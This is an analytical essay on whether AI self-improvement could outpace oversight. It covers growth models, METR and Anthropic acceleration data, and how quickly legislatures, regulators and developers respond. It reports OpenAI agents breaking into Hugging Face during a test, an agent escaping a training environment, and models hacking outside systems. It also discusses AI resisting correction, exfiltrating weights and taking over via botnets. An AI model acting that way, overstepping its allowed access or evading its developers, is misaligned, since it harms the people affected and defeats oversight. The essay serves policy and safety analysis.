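In Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), A is the level of the technology, which for AI means the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

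λ measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed team could improve the software by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, the easy ideas go first and the same team achieves a smaller percentage each year. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because the number of researchers has grown too.

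Automation lets the workforce grow without hiring. Suppose that AI does all the research and that C is the computing power devoted to it. If A measures how much research the software gets out of each unit of computing power, then L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Better software now helps by enlarging the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent. With C fixed, the exponent 1+λ−β decides what happens:

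- Below 1, the software keeps improving, but its percentage growth slows down. At an exponent of ½, for example, A grows with the square of time.
- At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes as long as the one before.
- Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. At 1.2 it takes about 87% as long. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into less than eight years, so the curve has a vertical asymptote, also called a singularity.

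Ord is not sure that anybody in the field expects A to become infinite. The claim is that the equation could fit well for a while before some limit takes over, as an exponential curve fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of food. Ord also points out that if A measures only efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. The model may therefore understate what would happen, because AI could also use its research time to make itself more intelligent.

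The letter r has caused some confusion because Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but usually by different amounts. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2. Mistaking the ratio for the exponent would then suggest that each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, when the correct figure is 87%. From here on, r means the ratio, which is roughly the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

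### Diminishing returns

β represents the first friction. Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the growth in the number of researchers. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

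The calculation uses the averages across the subfields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of AI training.

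| Doubling of A | Its length in months | Months since full automation | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. If the table continued forever, its doublings would total less than 19 months, so the asymptote comes less than two months after the last row. This is a good reason to trust the early rows more than the late ones.

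The inputs are also uncertain. Two of the three subfields have 90% intervals that extend below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Another study, of computer chess, gives a central estimate of 0.83. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, and the standard model caps λ at 1. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, r would be just under 1. That probably understates r, because the data determine λ and β only jointly, and a lower λ would tend to come with a lower β.

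A deeper problem is that the data come from years when computing power grew rapidly alongside research staff. Some progress credited to researchers may have depended on the extra hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, improves results much more in large training runs than in small ones. If computing power were fixed, r would then be lower than history suggests. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of tools, and including these would raise r.

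An r above 1 is a reasonable central guess, but economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Nobody knows whether the models hold for a research workforce that grows a hundredfold in months.

### Whether compute would run short

Researchers need compute (computing power) to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) express the dispute over this bottleneck through one parameter, σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. σ is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

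If σ is above 1, labour can substitute for compute. Good researchers can make up for a shortage of compute by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. The loop then accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, as in the standard model.

If σ is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but only in proportion to its importance in research. If labour and compute matter equally, the loop accelerates only when half of λ exceeds β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, a loop that would accelerate under easy substitution now slows down.

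If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of compute caps research output, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as AI improves. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ is based on 27 observations of staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted heavily towards it. This gives a σ of 2.58, well into the range where an intelligence explosion is possible.

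Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. As those models grew, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing. More efficient software would not help either, because it makes experiments and the largest models cheaper in the same proportion.

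Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate falls to 0.89, below the threshold, if compute prices are calculated differently.

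Lessons from small experiments may not hold for large models, though researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs with some success. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to extrapolate does not affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. Extrapolation would affect this only if AI kept getting better at it, so that experiments could shrink relative to the models they were meant to improve.

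### Data and tasks that resist automation

Models also need training data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly escaped this limit with reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. This method suits AI research because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less well because experiments are slow, noisy and expensive. A shortage of data might therefore slow some abilities, such as those in biology, more than it slows the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

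Tasks that resist automation could limit how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, analysed what happens when AI speeds up coding but not the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time, and progress requires coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and get twice as much done, but no further improvement in coding would help. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

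The standard model leaves out this problem because it counts all labour in the same units. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

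An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster but still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the fixed stock of compute has to cover all of them, so the number of AI workers does not grow. Tadepalli gives each a measure of returns comparable to r, and the lower one determines whether growth accelerates. Full automation is not necessary if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

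Tadepalli estimates the returns to efficiency at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) by that of research staff (0.86 a year), both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After subtracting the progress that came from extra compute, Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45.

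Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, and its returns are barely above the threshold. The 95% ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges spanning the published evidence, and 49% produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it cannot settle the dispute over σ.

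According to the same simulations, knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons, the most famous statistic in the debate, would remove almost none.

### Training runs and generation time

A large training run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, though Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much time this can save. Ord's paper shows that such delays change the mathematics of the whole model of capability growth.

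The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to finish a better system before it can help them build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it is fixed at three months, there are four cycles a year. Even if each cycle multiplied the system's ability by a million, that ability would still be finite at the end of the year, so there can be no vertical asymptote.

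In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave an example of how computing speed could grow without limit in a finite time. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because each takes half as long as the one before.

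Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T_n be the time that the nth turn of the loop takes, and ΔA_n the improvement it brings. The growth of A has a vertical asymptote if and only if the sum of all the T_n is finite and the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so there is no asymptote, however large the improvement per turn. If the sum of the times is finite, adding the same small amount at every turn is enough to produce an asymptote.

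Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. Each way of improving AI probably has a minimum duration. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains from doing so are limited while the model stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the current method of printing chips could take decades.

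Growth is more likely to be faster than exponential for some time without approaching an asymptote. In Ord's sketch of how this might happen, AI first shortens generation times from human towards machine timescales, and growth accelerates. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress continues as a steady but much steeper exponential, then levels off when it reaches limits of hardware, algorithms or data.

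This rules out the most dramatic version of takeoff, but the steeper exponential could still be far too fast for people to handle. It also means that people can't tell from any finite record of progress whether a singularity is coming. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would look like the start of one, but it is also consistent with a curve that never reaches one.

### Measured progress

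METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they take is used to measure each task's difficulty. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

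The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was, but it cannot explain the recent trend, because leading models had passed the easy stretch by March 2025.

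A more serious limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's November update also covered work that depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a direction for research is closer to these tasks than to fixing a program.

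*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend in the length of tasks that models can complete with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. Lower figures are unsurprising because real work is messier than a test, but the slower growth is more important because the argument for a fast takeoff depends on the trend.

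A model's time horizon could rise to infinity without the model having unlimited intelligence. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But code is only one part of research, and as in Kwa's example, it may not be the bottleneck.

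A broader measure divides Anthropic's research and development into 378 task types and weights each by the staff time spent on it. The share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is closer to what Tadepalli calls capability, but Anthropic rated its own tasks and published only the totals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining 74% is work that AI will soon take over or work that is hard to automate.

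None of these shares measures how much faster research goes as a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this using internal data that no outside group had seen before. METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

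Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Readers cannot check part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

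Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, and AI has sped up progress only in algorithms, so these must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have sped up labour by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's best guess is that AI currently speeds up labour about ten times.

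Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12 times, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems. Cotra's second step assumes that σ equals 1, which Whitfill and Wu could not establish. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the doubling strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, since AI is better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He considers it only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. A doubling rules out the view that a shortage of compute would prevent any large speed-up, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Developers were also adding compute throughout the period, so nobody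 has yet observed the modelled loop, in which software improves itself on a fixed amount of hardware.

### Three growth paths

The models and measurements are compatible with three broad paths. Suppose AI software initially doubles in quality every 4.5 months in each path, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues.

On the steady path, growth stays exponential, either because diminishing returns cancel out the gains from automation or because some essential task still depends on people. Steady growth can still be fast. If METR's current trend continued, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

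On the accelerating path, progress speeds up and then settles at a higher pace. A minimum generation time could stop the acceleration, as could a shortage of compute that more staff can only partly offset. For example, if the acceleration stops after the third doubling, progress settles at a little over twice its starting pace.

On the explosive path, r stays well above 1, nothing else slows progress, and each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Ord's argument implies that this cannot go on indefinitely, but it could last for many doublings. Nine doublings would multiply software quality by 512.

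| Path | Months to the first 512-fold gain | Months to the next 512-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Accelerating | 22 | 18 |
| Explosive | 17 | 1.5 |

If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, it already supports the accelerating path over the steady one. The explosive path depends on estimates of r and σ that could easily fall on either side of the threshold. Over the first nine doublings, the explosive path gets only about five months ahead of the accelerating one, so an institution that needs two years to act would be too late on either path.

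## How fast oversight institutions adapt

A legislature can easily take two years to pass a law and bring it into force, while a developer can switch off its own model in an afternoon. Response time includes the time to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, and institutions that are quick at one of these steps are often slow at another. For example, a regulator may hear of an incident within days but lack the power to act on it, and a company with that power may ignore its own staff's warnings for months.

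### Making a law and using it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that the proposal predated ChatGPT by 18 months and addressed uses such as facial recognition. Negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models later.

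Parts of the timetable slipped as well. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and the EU has since delayed some of the most important rules. The EU appointed the Act's 60-member scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026.

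Regulators can apply an existing law much faster than legislators can pass a new one. The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information 22 days after its powers under the AI Act began. If the Act covers a new danger, those 22 days are a better guide to how quickly the Commission would respond than the time it took to pass the Act. The Act did not clearly cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because it largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, and the OpenAI agents that broke in were taking part in a test.

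California moved faster. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill of Wiener's in 2024, so the process took almost two years counting from that first attempt. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took about as long. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

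Laws in California and New York help officials notice problems sooner. A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company. All these deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of the incident, so none of them limits how long the developer takes to discover it.

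Reporting a dangerous AI system to the state does not by itself stop it. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an expert study, commissioned by Newsom, whose proposals would let California order a dangerous model shut down and make companies prove that the off switch works. Until the state has such a power, it could learn of a runaway system within a day and still depend on the developer to deal with it.

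### Washington in the autumn of 2026

Congress has been slower than the states. In April 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bipartisan bill to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later it had stalled, along with dozens of other proposals. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill requiring an off switch, but it attracted too little interest to advance. Parekh adds that the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee expected no vote on AI legislation before 2027.

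The White House preferred voluntary measures, which take less time. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, dated 9 September 2026, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the testing framework that supports an executive order of 2 June.

Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Seventeen days after that, on 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls and an independent board committee, in addition to the external audits.

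Six competing companies and a government agreed on the accord in seventeen days, which is very fast. But nobody can compel the companies to carry it out. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's appeal.

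The executive branch can act much faster when it already has the legal power. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order needed no vote in Congress. Restricting who can use the models is a much smaller step than ordering Anthropic to stop running them, but the order suggests that a government can intervene without first spending two years on legislation.

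### Responses within days

Outside AI, US authorities responded quickly when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. On Thursday 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to request another $100 billion the next day. California's banking regulator closed it on Friday. By Sunday evening the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had guaranteed every deposit at the bank and opened a new lending facility for other banks. They could do this over a weekend because Congress had written an exception for systemic risk into banking law in 1991.

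Supervisors had noticed the bank's weaknesses long before the run. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, and that officials had not forced it to fix them. The authorities therefore took three days to respond counting from the run, but more than a year counting from the early warnings. Any estimate for AI will have the same ambiguity, because people rarely agree at the time on what the first sign of trouble was.

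Findings about encryption in late 2026 also drew quick responses. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group, which VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They told the US government first and withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer standards faster.

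Here people noticed and decided within days or weeks, but acting will take longer. Even the two companies that made the discoveries don't plan to complete their own switch until the first half of 2027. Noticing was also easy in this case because the companies understood what they had found and wanted to report it. Overseers would not get that help from an AI system that was resisting correction.

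### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a collection he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In his account, laws are written as if technology will not change, so they become outdated when it does. Meanwhile, the legislatures, agencies and courts that should update them are getting slower, partly because they have accumulated so many procedures. The gap would therefore widen even if technology advanced at a constant speed.

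David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why starting oversight earlier often fails. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the economy has grown around the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission of 1908, which thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Its members could not have written sensible rules about smog or suburban sprawl.

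The AI Act's early focus on facial recognition is a mild case of the same mistake. Collingridge thought control was still possible. He recommended making decisions that people could easily reverse once they learned more, and keeping technologies flexible for as long as possible.

Rapid progress worsens the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on and hard to fix once people depend on it. Decades passed between the first clear evidence that cars caused harm and the point at which cities could no longer do without them, so people had time to add seat belts, speed limits and catalytic converters. If AI moves from harmless to entrenched in two years, the period in which people understand the problem and can still fix it easily may be shorter than one session of a legislature.

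### Comparing the rates

Oversight institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes, but the stronger claim that they cannot keep up with AI has to be tested by comparing their response times with how much AI advances in the meantime. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that leading models can complete grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) while an institution takes t months to respond.

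The table applies this formula to several response times. The last column shows the results if growth accelerates, with each doubling taking 76% as long as the one before, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, until the pace settles after the third doubling.

| Response | Time | Growth at a steady rate | Growth if progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report under New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1.02-fold | 1.02-fold |
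| A wait of two weeks, close to California's reporting deadline | 2 weeks | 1.09-fold | 1.09-fold |
| Agency standards with a six-month deadline | 6 months | 3.2-fold | 3.7-fold |
| California's SB 53, from introduction to signature | 9 months | 5.7-fold | 10-fold |
| A two-year legislative process | 24 months | about 100-fold | about 7,400-fold |

A legislature that started work on a law when models could do tasks that take a person 27 hours would finish when they could do tasks that take 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The law would deal with systems that were no longer the most advanced. A body that needed two weeks to act would face almost the same systems as when it started.

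Acceleration barely affects growth during a two-week response, but it multiplies growth during a two-year process by more than 70. If doubling times kept shortening without a floor, all the doublings together would take only 15 months, so the formula could not cover a two-year process. A faster takeoff therefore makes slow institutions nearly irrelevant well before it makes quick ones ineffective.

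The condition on pace requires AI to advance faster than the fastest body that can stop it can act. Most complaints about slow regulation show only that AI advances faster than Congress acts. The fastest body is usually the developer, and developers have acted quickly. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. A doubling time of 3.6 months is far too slow to outpace a developer that notices a problem and wants to stop.

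Companies can be slow to act on safety warnings. On the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a company ignores a warning for six months, the length of the tasks AI can complete more than triples, even if engineers then need only an hour to switch the system off. Competition gives companies a reason to hesitate before acting on a warning. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic postponed training its next models by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

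### Why task length is a poor measure of danger

A 100-fold increase in task length does not make AI 100 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on whether a model would resist its developers, what accounts and machines it can reach, and how well other people have secured theirs. Task length describes one model working on one task, while the danger may come from many copies working together, as it did when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face.

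Dangerous abilities may also arrive in steps. A system that can keep copies of itself running on stolen servers may be much harder to stop than one that almost can, while further improvement may matter less. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one at Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

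The time institutions have to adapt depends on how far today's systems are from the dangerous step. If that step requires M times the present task length, and task length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, institutions have 3.6 × log₂(M) months. A tenfold margin gives them about a year, and a twofold margin gives them 3.6 months. An evaluator that raises the alarm at a tenth of the dangerous level instead of half therefore helps a slow regulator as much as a reform that cuts eight months from its procedures. However, nobody knows M, or whether task length is the right scale for measuring the distance.

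### Rules prepared in advance

One reply to the comparison is that governments can do most of the slow work in advance. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges. They suggest emergency response plans, procedures agreed with data centre operators, and ways to pause particular research workloads. A government with such a plan would respond to an alarm by using a power it already had, as the American authorities did in the bank run.

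Preparing powers in advance runs into Collingridge's dilemma, because whoever drafts a power has to guess what it should cover. General powers age better than detailed rules. The Commission's power to demand information from a model's provider will still be useful if the next danger is one nobody imagined, but a list of forbidden uses may not be. Broad powers can be abused, though. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written rule could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured.

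Legislators can also speed up the agencies that fill in the details. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, wants laws that set firm deadlines for regulators, with default rules that take effect if regulators miss them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned the burial of certain wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by fixed dates. Delay would have hurt the companies that produced the waste, so they had a reason to want the standards finished. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed framework would give government experts six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires.

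Whether companies need approval before they proceed matters more than how quickly regulators must act. Under most current rules, a company may proceed unless somebody stops it, so each month of delay lets AI development get further ahead of oversight. If companies had to wait for approval, as drug makers do, a slow regulator would hold up AI development instead. Capabilities could then outpace oversight only if companies evaded the rule or had already lost control of their systems. But an approval requirement would also make the regulator's errors and delays much more harmful, which is why the industry and its political allies resist it.

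### AI in government

Regulators could use AI themselves, and Chan and colleagues recommend finding ways to bring it safely into policymaking. They also note that risks and defences could advance at the same speed in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program can often help to repair it. Defences are more likely to fall behind in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture, transport and inject each dose of vaccine.

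Government has a similar bottleneck. AI can read logs, compare incident reports and draft a regulation overnight, but it can't shorten a public consultation, an election cycle or the time a judge gives the parties to reply. Suppose that analysis and drafting take 6 months of a 24-month legislative process and that AI makes them instant. The process still takes 18 months, during which task length grows 32-fold. That is much less than the 100-fold growth over 24 months, but the resulting law would still be obsolete.

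The gain from AI assistance is greater for bodies that already have the power to act but have too few staff to understand what they see. If the Commission's AI office spends two months reading a company's documents before it is confident enough to decide, AI could remove most of its response time. The AI's help would have to be trustworthy, which Chan and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

### Adaptation buffers and slow diffusion

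Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, offered a more hopeful view of timing in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Only a few well-funded companies can build the first AI systems with a given dangerous ability, but the cost then falls quickly, and eventually almost anyone can use that ability. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that society should use it to prepare, for example by improving its defences against biological attacks, instead of trying to permanently stop the technology from spreading.

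Buffers, the delays before new AI capabilities become widely available, give institutions a useful warning about misuse because the leading companies' models show what criminals will have later, but they may be short. In May 2026 the researchers Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models lag the best closed ones by four months, in a study that Chan and colleagues cite. That is enough time to patch many programs but not to build a vaccine factory.

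The buffer offers much less protection against loss of control. Toner's scheme assumes that the first companies to have a dangerous ability can handle it and that trouble comes when others get it. But a system that resists its own developer may cause trouble before anyone else has a copy. The buffer would then protect people only against later, cheaper versions of the same system.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products across society. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. American factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first had to rebuild them around many small motors instead of one large steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar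 delay for AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and think this gives society time to learn from small failures. They also expect familiar safeguards, such as limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, to keep AI systems under control.

AI capability takes time to turn into economic power. A hospital or power company that gives AI little authority has little to lose if the AI goes wrong, so slow adoption should limit the dependence that makes a failure hard to reverse. But it does not slow every route to loss of control. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their most advanced systems internally first, where outsiders may see very little. AI already writes most of Anthropic's approved code, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so without being adopted by customers. Slow adoption therefore gives society at large more time to adapt, but gives hardly any to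 a developer whose own systems are the problem.

### Slowing AI's work on its successors

If institutions can't become much faster, people could try to slow AI development. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, as long as researchers used it to make the models safer. He then set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) summarises them: risk assessments, testing by bodies that can block a model, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and thresholds that halt training or use when safety has not kept up with capability.

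Anthropic CEO Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on AI in the form of a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version, during which the new model can still do safety and security work. The 14 days could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

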